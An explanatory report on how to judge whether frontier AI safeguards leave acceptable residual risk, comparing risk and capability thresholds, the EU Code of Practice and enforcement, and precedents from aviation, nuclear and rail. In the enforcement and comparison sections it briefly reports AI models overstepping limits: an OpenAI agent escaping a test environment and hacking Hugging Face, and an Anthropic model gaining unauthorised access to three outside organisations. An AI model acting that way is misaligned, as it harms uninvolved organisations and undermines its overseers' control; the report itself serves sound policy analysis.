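# Standards for judging whether AI risk mitigation is good enough

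## What it means for a mitigation to be good enough

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, put safeguards around those models before release because many of their abilities can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can find security holes for the engineers who run a payment network can find the same holes for a thief. Safeguards reduce this danger but don't eliminate it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept.

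An acceptability standard is a rule for deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and whether it may go ahead with the risk that remains. Developers, regulators, courts and insurers all need such rules, but they don't all use the same one. A regulator might set a numerical limit, while a court might ask what a careful company would have done. Applying two different standards can lead to opposite decisions about the same model with the same safeguards.

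### Risk and residual risk

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international safety standards. Multiplying the two, as is usually done, gives the expected loss, but this doesn't distinguish a likely smaller loss from an unlikely larger one. A 50% chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $500 million both have an expected loss of $5 million, though few people would treat them alike. For this reason, regulators who limit deaths mostly set separate limits for accidents of different sizes instead of using a single figure.

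Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes hazards from risks in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), its statement of how it reaches decisions. A hazard is the potential for harm that lies in a thing's own properties, and risk is the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in some specified way. The distinction applies well to AI. A model's skill at writing malware is a hazard. The risk also depends on how many criminals want to use that skill, whether they can access the model, and how well their targets have prepared. A very able model behind strict access controls may therefore pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download.

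A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the severity of harm from an AI system. For example, training a model to refuse certain requests lowers the chance of harm, and helping likely targets detect an attack early lowers its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes transferring risk to someone else or simply accepting it, although general management standards count both as ways of "treating" a risk. Insurance, for instance, changes who pays for a harm but does not make the harm less likely or less severe.

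Inherent risk is the risk before any mitigation, and residual risk is what remains once the mitigations are in place. Acceptability standards concern the residual risk, so judging whether a safeguard is good enough requires knowing the inherent risk of the model it is used on. Suppose a filter stops three out of four attempts at misuse and reduces the chance of harm in proportion. On a model with a 4% yearly chance of causing some harm, the filter lowers the chance to 1%. On a model with a 40% chance, the same filter lowers it to 10%. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate if a developer moves them unchanged to a more capable one.

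HSE prefers "tolerable" to "acceptable" for most of the risks it permits. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with to gain some benefit, confident that the risk is worth taking and that someone is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable even if some people would not agree to bear it. Most acceptability standards for AI are tolerability standards in this sense, since the people who would suffer the loss have rarely had a say.

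### How much remains, how much is allowed, how sure to be

When a company announces that a model is safe enough, it has answered three questions: how much risk remains, how much risk the standard allows, and how sure the company must be that the remaining risk is below the allowed amount. People often treat these as one question, but separating them is useful because they require different kinds of evidence.

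How much risk remains is a factual question, but it is very hard to answer for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues note that there have been few past incidents, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgment. They add that nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them.

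How much risk a standard should allow is a value judgment that testing cannot settle. It includes deciding how to weigh harms to some people against benefits to others. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this judgment, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

Deciding how certain a developer must be means deciding which mistake is worse, holding back a safe model or releasing an unsafe one. Suppose a standard allows a 1% yearly chance of some harm, and a developer's best estimate is 0.8%, with a plausible range from 0.2% to 2%. The model passes if a best estimate suffices, but fails if the developer must show that the chance is very probably below 1%. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to require a safety margin between the developer's estimate and the limit. Koessler and colleagues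 would widen the margin for more severe and less reversible harms, and HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to reveal everything the model can do, and users getting around the mitigations. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often omit the margin when they apply their own limits.

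A company that sets a strict risk limit but demands little proof that it has met it can run more risk than one that carefully stays under a looser limit. If a company picks its limit after seeing the risk estimate, it will be tempted to choose one that the estimate meets. If it must pick the limit beforehand, it will be tempted to adjust the estimate instead, which is uncertain enough to allow this. Koessler and colleagues still recommend setting limits in advance, and suggest outside assessors as one check on the estimates.

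HSE concedes that the line between assessing a risk and managing it is often very difficult to draw. For example, whoever chooses the time period for counting harm is judging which harms matter before anyone has measured them. Twelve months suits a company's yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a twelve-month count would miss most of what a model contributed to one.

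### What companies promised in Seoul

Many frontier developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it does about them. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by March 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts of this kind as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

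Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu.ai, promised such frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each signatory to "set out thresholds" at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. The company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model.

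This wording is strong, but it sets no threshold and gives no method for finding one. Each company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A closing note lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, provided that someone can check for a breach. In effect, the signatories must set a standard for acceptable risk but can choose almost any standard. A company can keep its promise by naming a capability that triggers stronger safeguards, without stating a probability or the size of a loss. Governments had no figure to offer either. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to start developing shared thresholds.

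### Four comparisons

The available standards differ most in what they compare the residual risk to. The simplest comparison is to a fixed limit, which the developer must get below regardless of what the mitigations cost or what other companies do. A risk threshold is such a limit, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger mitigations, serve as a proxy for risk thresholds.

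Under a cost test, the developer estimates what the next safeguard would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and may stop when the safeguard is not worth its cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works this way. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is also a cost test, but it favours safety by letting the developer stop only when the cost of reducing risk further would grossly exceed the benefit. Reasonable care, the conduct that negligence law requires of anyone whose acts may harm others, is also partly a cost test.

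A developer can also justify its mitigations by comparison with others. It might show that it uses the methods practitioners accept as the best now in use, that its model adds little to the risk rival models already pose, or that a similar level of risk is accepted in an older industry. If it compares only methods, however, a developer can match the best safeguards in its field without ever estimating its own residual risk.

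The remaining comparison is between the harm and the money available to pay for it. Here the size of the loss matters far more than its likelihood. Risk managers have a related idea, "risk-bearing capacity", which Ziosi and colleagues describe as the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company whose victims never manage to sue it would have plenty of this capacity, but the victims would still get nothing, so a standard meant to protect them has to start from the money that would reach them.

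In 2001, HSE similarly sorted the criteria that health, safety and environmental regulators use, and raised an objection to each. An "equity-based" criterion starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection and usually becomes a fixed limit. It can push regulators towards worst-case assumptions, which overstate the risk and lead to precautions out of proportion to what they achieve. A "utility-based" criterion compares the cost of a measure with its benefits, but sets no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear. A "technology-based" criterion requires state-of-the-art controls everywhere, which, taken literally, would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

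Ability to pay is missing from that list, perhaps because a workplace regulator deals mainly with injury and death, which money does not undo. HSE answered the objections by combining the criteria. It sets a ceiling on risk, applies a cost test below that ceiling, and expects good technology throughout. HSE has kept this approach, and in 2025 it was moving the framework to new web pages with no intention of changing its principles.

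Koessler and colleagues also mention that a risk may be acceptable because the people exposed to it have consented. Consent does not fit among the four comparisons because it concerns who decides, and a person may consent to a risk that fails all four.

Choosing among the standards requires a legal, ethical or precedent-based argument. A legal argument is that a statute, a regulation or a line of court decisions already binds the developer to the standard. An ethical argument is that the standard follows from a principle about what people may do to one another, such as a right to a minimum of protection. An argument from precedent is that AI should meet the standard society already accepts for other risks, such as those from driving or nuclear power.

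Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in other fields set a permitted level of risk. They found that most seem to have copied limits from another industry or country, while few systematically worked out the costs and benefits. Copying is quick and spares regulators from putting a price on a life, but it also carries over the ethical view behind the original limit, usually without anyone stating it. Copied limits may suit AI badly, since its benefits could be unlike those of any industry the limits came from.

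### A case with fixed numbers

The differences are easier to see in a single invented case. A developer has a model that could help a criminal cause a $500 million loss. If the developer releases it without safeguards, the chance of that loss is 4% a year. A set of safeguards, package A, costs $5 million a year and lowers the chance to 1%. Adding package B to A costs another $10 million a year and lowers the chance to 0.4%.

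| What the developer does | Yearly cost of mitigations | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | $0 | 4% | $20 million |
| Adds package A | $5 million | 1% | $5 million |
| Adds packages A and B | $15 million | 0.4% | $2 million |

The last column shows the expected yearly loss, which is the chance multiplied by $500 million. Package A reduces this loss by $15 million, and package B reduces it by another $3 million. Both packages reduce only the likelihood of success, so if the criminal succeeds, the victims still lose the full $500 million. The expected losses of $5 million and $2 million are averages. The actual loss is zero in nearly every year and $500 million in a rare one.

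Small yearly chances also add up. If the yearly chance p stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such loss in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is about 34% for the unguarded model, just under 10% with package A, and about 4% with both packages.

The case is simpler than real life because it gives exact percentages. A real developer would have a range for each one, and people would disagree about the range. The figures also leave out the model's value to its users and what the same criminal could get from a rival's model.

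## Limits on risk and on model capability

A fixed limit is the simplest standard to state, but choosing the figure and checking whether a model meets it are harder.

### How a risk threshold works

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be, such as a 0.5% chance a year of a cyberattack that costs $500 million. Whoever sets the threshold first chooses the type of harm, and then the severity and likelihood to allow. The developer estimates the risk that its model would pose with the planned safeguards and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, until the estimate is low enough or the developer abandons the release. In the simplest version, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, the developer may use any safeguards that reduce the risk enough. A regulator therefore doesn't have to know which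 safeguards work best, and developers have a reason to look for cheaper ones.

A risk limit has to specify which effects count as harm, since a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has too many consequences for its makers to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using the model. This would include an attack by a criminal using the model but exclude the hardship of workers displaced by AI. The limit also has to specify where the harm occurs. American nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to society. An AI limit may have to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can hit a target anywhere.

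How strict a numerical limit is also depends on how broadly the harm is defined. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict. A company that writes its own limits could loosen them by dividing a harm into parts and applying the same number to each part. If it splits cyberattacks into attacks on banks, hospitals, power grids and telephone networks, and accepts a 0.5% yearly chance of each, it accepts a yearly chance of about 2% in all.

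In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the manufacturers, sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says such catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as a target of one accident per 10 million hours, shared among about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal crash.

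British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, a cost test applies, and the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Aviation and nuclear power measure risk per flight-hour or plant-year, so the total risk grows with the industry even if everyone complies. A limit per AI model would have the same weakness. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 0.4% yearly chance of causing a large loss. Each meets a 0.5% limit, but the chance of at least one such loss in the year is about 2%.

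### Why AI developers test capabilities instead

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These thresholds are more practical because a company can test whether a model finds security holes, but not how many criminals want to exploit them or how well banks have prepared. Koessler and colleagues consider capability test results much less uncertain than risk estimates.

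Some regulators use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

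Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta uses its thresholds to decide when to stop development or withhold a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards at each higher threshold.

Few thresholds are based on a stated amount of harm. OpenAI comes close, since it counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to this definition. Even if it did, the definition would exclude many harms, including the $500 million loss in the invented case, which is hundreds of times too small to count as severe.

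### Deriving one limit from the other

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies keep capability thresholds as the working rule but use risk thresholds to help set them. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's abilities to harm. It uses this map to look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and for the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and crossing it triggers those safeguards.

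In the invented case, suppose eight criminal groups a year try to use the unguarded model for the $500 million attack, and each has a one-in-200 chance of success. The yearly chance of a loss is then about 4%. If the limit is 0.5%, each group's chance must be no higher than about one in 1,600. The developer must then find the level of skill at which a model would raise a group's chance above one in 1,600, and set its capability threshold there. To keep the present model within the limit, its safeguards must cut the risk by a factor of eight.

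The hard part is connecting a test result to that one-in-1,600 chance. A test might show that the model breaks into nine out of ten practice networks, but working out what this means for a criminal attacking a real bank takes expert judgment. With the derivation, the company makes this estimate earlier, while it is writing its policy and no particular release depends on the answer, but the risk is still uncertain.

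Koessler and colleagues see two problems with setting capability thresholds without any figure for risk. A company has no common unit for comparing dangers, so it may be strict about one and lax about another without noticing. It may also set thresholds too low, because companies have mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is.

The paper advises against letting the risk figure decide everything, because the estimates are so poor. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or run further tests with outside evaluators. The paper would even allow a company to keep a capability threshold that appears too loose, if the ability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a company that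 is honestly unsure, but it also gives companies an easy way to set aside estimates they dislike.

Since 2024, most of the follow-up has been research on risk models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that splits an attack into steps, estimates how each would go without AI, and uses benchmark scores to judge how much AI changes it. The results are then combined into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk. Rodriguez and colleagues instead look for the steps that take attackers the most resources and estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed. Ziosi and colleagues say the field is still at an early stage, and they find that companies most often define acceptable risk by capabilities alone.

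### The acceptance procedure in the EU Code

The EU has turned part of this approach into a formal procedure. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice (2025) to meet their duties under the AI Act. The rules for the most advanced models are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The lead drafters assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

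Under the criteria in Measure 4.1, the provider (the company that offers the model) must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. It must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do, so that the provider has defined that tier before a model reaches it. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why using them this way keeps the risk acceptable.

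The provider then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code gives no figure. The provider must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, if earlier estimates turned out to be three times too low, a margin smaller than a factor of three would be hard to defend. With capability tiers, the provider adds a margin by setting the trigger below the dangerous level of capability.

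Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed with developing a model, using it or putting it on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before going further. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market. Before a release, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, gives the safety margins and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail.

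This resembles the loop that other industries use, except that the provider sets the criteria itself. The FAA tells aircraft makers how rare a catastrophic failure must be, but nobody tells an AI company where to set its tiers. The Code doesn't require a numerical limit either. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate". A company could therefore follow the entire procedure without stating what chance of disaster it accepts.

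The main protection against lax criteria is the requirement to justify them. Its effectiveness depends on whether the Commission rejects weak justifications.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when the Commission tests a model it can ask for as much access as the company's employees have, and can require the company to switch off logging so that the company doesn't see what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model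 off the market before opening formal proceedings if the model appears at first sight to infringe the rules.

The European Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in late August, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. There were about ten of them, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. She added that the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate the models.

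OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention because of incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models escaping control. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, is a member of the panel (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

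Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Code, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, goes further because its Measure 4.2 also covers development.

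In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The publicly known questions are about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has told a company that its tiers are too lax or its safety margin too small, so it is still unknown how strict Measure 4.1 is in practice.

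### Objections to both kinds of limit

Critics of risk thresholds object mainly that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Past incidents are few, and a precise figure can hide how much of it is guesswork. Rare failures in other industries are hard to observe too. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test flight could confirm the aviation limit. Engineers calculate the probability instead, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the later version of its guidance, covers how to do the calculation and justify the assumptions and data behind it.

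Calculations of this kind work better for machine parts than for deliberate attacks. If two pumps fail independently, an engineer can multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail together. But people who attack an AI safeguard look for its weak points and share what they find. If one trick gets past two safeguards, multiplying their failure rates gives an answer that is far too low.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of this objection, so they want risk figures to inform decisions but not determine them. They also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. This approach works reasonably well for a company that wants to make good decisions, but it is less useful to a regulator, who would find it difficult to penalise a company for exceeding a figure that was only one consideration among several. Still, refusing to estimate risk doesn't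 avoid the problem, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes that level down.

A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could judge the increase in risk at each stage, from forming the idea to releasing the weapon. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. However, small biases compound when the stages are multiplied. If five assessors each put their stage 20% too low, the final estimate is only about a third of what it should be. Assessors who share an employer could well lean the same way, so it matters that some come from outside the company.

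Capability thresholds have this problem too, because a company that tests its model half-heartedly will find fewer dangerous abilities. Someone independent has to check both the capability tests and the risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues think that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates. This work takes skilled people. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

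The most serious objection to capability thresholds is that a developer can comply with one without knowing how much risk is left. Suppose the developer in the invented case has a policy that any model able to break into payment networks must have package A. Installing package A satisfies the policy, but the yearly chance of a $500 million loss is still 1%, and nothing in the policy would lead the company to notice this or to consider package B.

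Deriving the threshold from a risk limit answers the objection at first, but the threshold goes out of date. If the number of criminal groups doubles, the same model with the same safeguards poses about twice the risk, and no capability test will detect the change. If banks fix the weaknesses that the model can find, the threshold becomes stricter than it needs to be. A company that relies on capability thresholds therefore has to repeat the derivation whenever conditions outside the model change, which requires the risk estimates it hoped to avoid.

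Some harms don't fit either kind of limit well. Discrimination and other rights violations, for instance, don't correspond to a level of model performance, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that even rough estimates capture them well.

### The invented case under a limit of 0.5%

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.5% a year on the chance of the $500 million loss. Without either package, the chance is 4%. Package A lowers it to 1%, which is still twice the limit, so the developer may not release the model with A alone. With both packages the chance is 0.4%, which is within the limit. The limit applies regardless of the extra $10 million a year that package B costs.

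These verdicts assume that the estimates are right. The next table shows what happens if the true risk is half or double the estimate, a modest error for a new technology with few past incidents.

| What the developer does | True risk is half the estimate | Estimate is right | True risk is double the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model unguarded | 2%: fails | 4%: fails | 8%: fails |
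| Adds package A | 0.5%: just passes | 1%: fails | 2%: fails |
| Adds packages A and B | 0.2%: passes | 0.4%: passes | 0.8%: fails |

An error of a factor of two in the risk estimates could change the verdict on either guarded version. If the estimates are double the true risk, the regulator has forced the developer to buy package B when A alone would have met the limit. If they are half the true risk, the developer has released a model that should have failed. The unguarded model would fail in both cases, because its estimated risk is eight times the limit.

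The developer would not discover the mistake from experience for a very long time. If the true chance of a loss with both packages is 0.4% a year, the developer has a 96% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it is 0.8%, the chance is still 92%, so ten years without a loss would do little to show which figure is right.

A safety margin protects against estimates that are too low, but it also causes more models that are safe enough to fail. To guard against an error of a factor of two, the developer would have to bring its estimate down to 0.25%. The model would then fail even with both packages, because together they cut the unguarded risk by a factor of 10 and this target requires a factor of 16. With a margin of 1.2, the estimate would only have to be below about 0.42%, and the same model would pass. Under the EU Code, the developer would propose the margin and have to justify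 it to the AI Office.

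## Standards borrowed from other industries

A regulator that needs a figure such as the 0.5% limit in the invented case can look at what society already accepts from aircraft, reactors or trains. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Society accepts a risk R from technology X.
2. AI resembles X in the respects that matter.
3. Therefore AI may impose the risk R, and no more.

The argument works only if people do accept R, the resemblance is close, and the total risk would still be acceptable after adding one more technology at that level. If a thousand new technologies each raised people's risk of accidental death by 0.1%, the risk would double, although each technology would look harmless by itself.

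### Whether people accept the risks they live with

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to try to estimate how much risk society accepts. Starr assumed that society arrives at an acceptable balance of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rate of an established activity shows how much risk people will accept for its benefits. Comparing activities such as driving, flying and mining, Starr found that people seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Applying this method to nuclear power, Starr estimated that a large conventional power station caused about four deaths a year and used that figure as the criterion for a nuclear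 one.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the calculations with Starr's data, and the relationships he had found mostly disappeared. The cube law came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their pay. Miners would earn something even in a safe job, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the basic work. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. For other voluntary activities, the best-fitting curve had risk rising with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities the power was about six, but that curve was fitted to only three points. The two curves also crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 separated them.

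The benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method. If the permitted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold error in the benefit changes the permitted risk by a factor of 1,000. The benefits of frontier AI are at least as hard to estimate, so a regulator could get almost any answer from such a formula.

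In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected that people don't necessarily accept the risks they live with, a problem that better statistics would not solve. They asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high. A risk can persist because people don't know about it, can't avoid it, or have failed to make anyone reduce it, as when lead in petrol poisoned people for decades.

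In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and another group of colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks. A commuter who drives because there is no train has chosen the car over staying at home, and might find the same danger intolerable once a railway opens. The argument from precedent requires a regulator to separate the risk level R from the benefits and alternatives that came with it, which on this view can't be done.

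Precedent still has some value as evidence. Otway and Cohen grant that it draws on real decisions, without the artificiality of a survey. A limit that a regulator set openly after weighing the benefits, and that has survived years of public challenge, is better evidence of acceptance than a death rate that nobody chose.

### Three rules that turn precedent into a number

French law requires a new railway or metro system to be *globalement au moins équivalent*, meaning at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The operator picks a reference system, measures its risk and shows that the new system's risk is no higher. Because the comparison covers overall safety, a driverless metro may handle one hazard worse if it makes up for this on others. The rule prevents safety from declining and doesn't require a theory of how much risk is acceptable. But it produces no number where there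 is nothing comparable, and it allows a new system to be as dangerous as the old one.

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes another rule, minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the lowest background death rate of any age group. The standard puts this at 2 in 10,000 a year, for children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries. A new transport system must not add noticeably to that rate. In practice, this limits any individual's risk of death from the system to 1 in 100,000 a year, a twentieth of the background rate. The limit is set this low because the same person also encounters other technical systems. The permitted risk is lower still for accidents that could kill many people at once.

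The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal comes to 5 in 10 million a year. A separate goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

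The nuclear goal and the railway limit both cap a new risk at a fraction of an existing death rate, but the nuclear goal is 20 times stricter because its fraction is a thousandth rather than a twentieth. Those fractions can't be derived from death rates, so somebody had to judge how small an added risk counts as negligible.

The death rates behind these standards also change for reasons unrelated to the technology. Death rates among European children have fallen far since engineers devised the railway rule, so an updated version would be stricter even if trains were just as safe and useful as before. In the United States, drug overdoses have raised the accidental death rate, so the 0.1% rule, taken literally, would now allow more deaths from reactors.

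### How closely AI resembles the older industries

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. They chose industries that can seriously harm the public, some of them across borders, and they concede that none resembles AI in all its key features. In all of these industries, the government defines the acceptable risk, the company has to prove that its product stays within it, and inspectors keep checking. They found that AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves. The European Commission's new enforcement powers have since changed this somewhat, but companies still propose their own criteria.

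Countries set different limits on acceptable risk even within one industry. Behrens and Özcan report that American nuclear operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French threshold is ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000. A regulator that wants to apply nuclear power's standard to AI must therefore choose which country's threshold to use.

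Nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI misuse, though it is the natural one for rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals leave out sabotage and theft of nuclear material because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour likewise covers equipment failures, not hijackings. In the invented case, the whole danger is a deliberate attack. The best-known numbers in nuclear and aviation safety therefore do not cover deliberate misuse, the kind of risk that many AI safeguards exist to reduce.

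Aviation also has a long record of similar machines doing similar work, which AI lacks. Airliners of one design fly for decades, and investigators study each crash. Frontier models don't stay in service long enough to build such a record. Less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was already testing a successor for release, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Experience with one model is some guide to the next, but there is no record of the next model's new abilities, which the developer most needs to know about.

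The older industries can also usually test a product without endangering strangers. A carmaker, for example, can crash prototypes on a closed track. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, likened this to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. Requiring approval just before release, as with a new car, would be too late to prevent this kind of harm.

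Like AI models, and unlike reactors, many medicines work in ways that nobody fully understands. Regulators approve them on the basis of trials. But a trial tests a drug for a particular illness, and the regulator weighs the side effects against the benefit to those patients. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. It may help one person write a letter and another break into a bank, and no trial could cover everything its users will try. The person who takes a medicine also normally bears the risk, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

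Automated vehicles can be judged against human drivers instead of another machine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But it takes a long time to prove. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below one per 100 million miles, the operator would need about 300 million miles without a death. Operators can get an answer sooner from injuries and minor crashes, if these reliably predict fatal ones.

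For an AI system that takes over a defined job, such as reading X-rays, "at least as safe as a competent professional" is a workable test. It is much less useful for judging safeguards against misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 security experts would agree to help a bank robber, and a model complies with one such request in 1,000. The robber can't approach 1,000 experts without somebody calling the police, but 1,000 independent attempts with the model would give him a 63% chance of getting help at least once.

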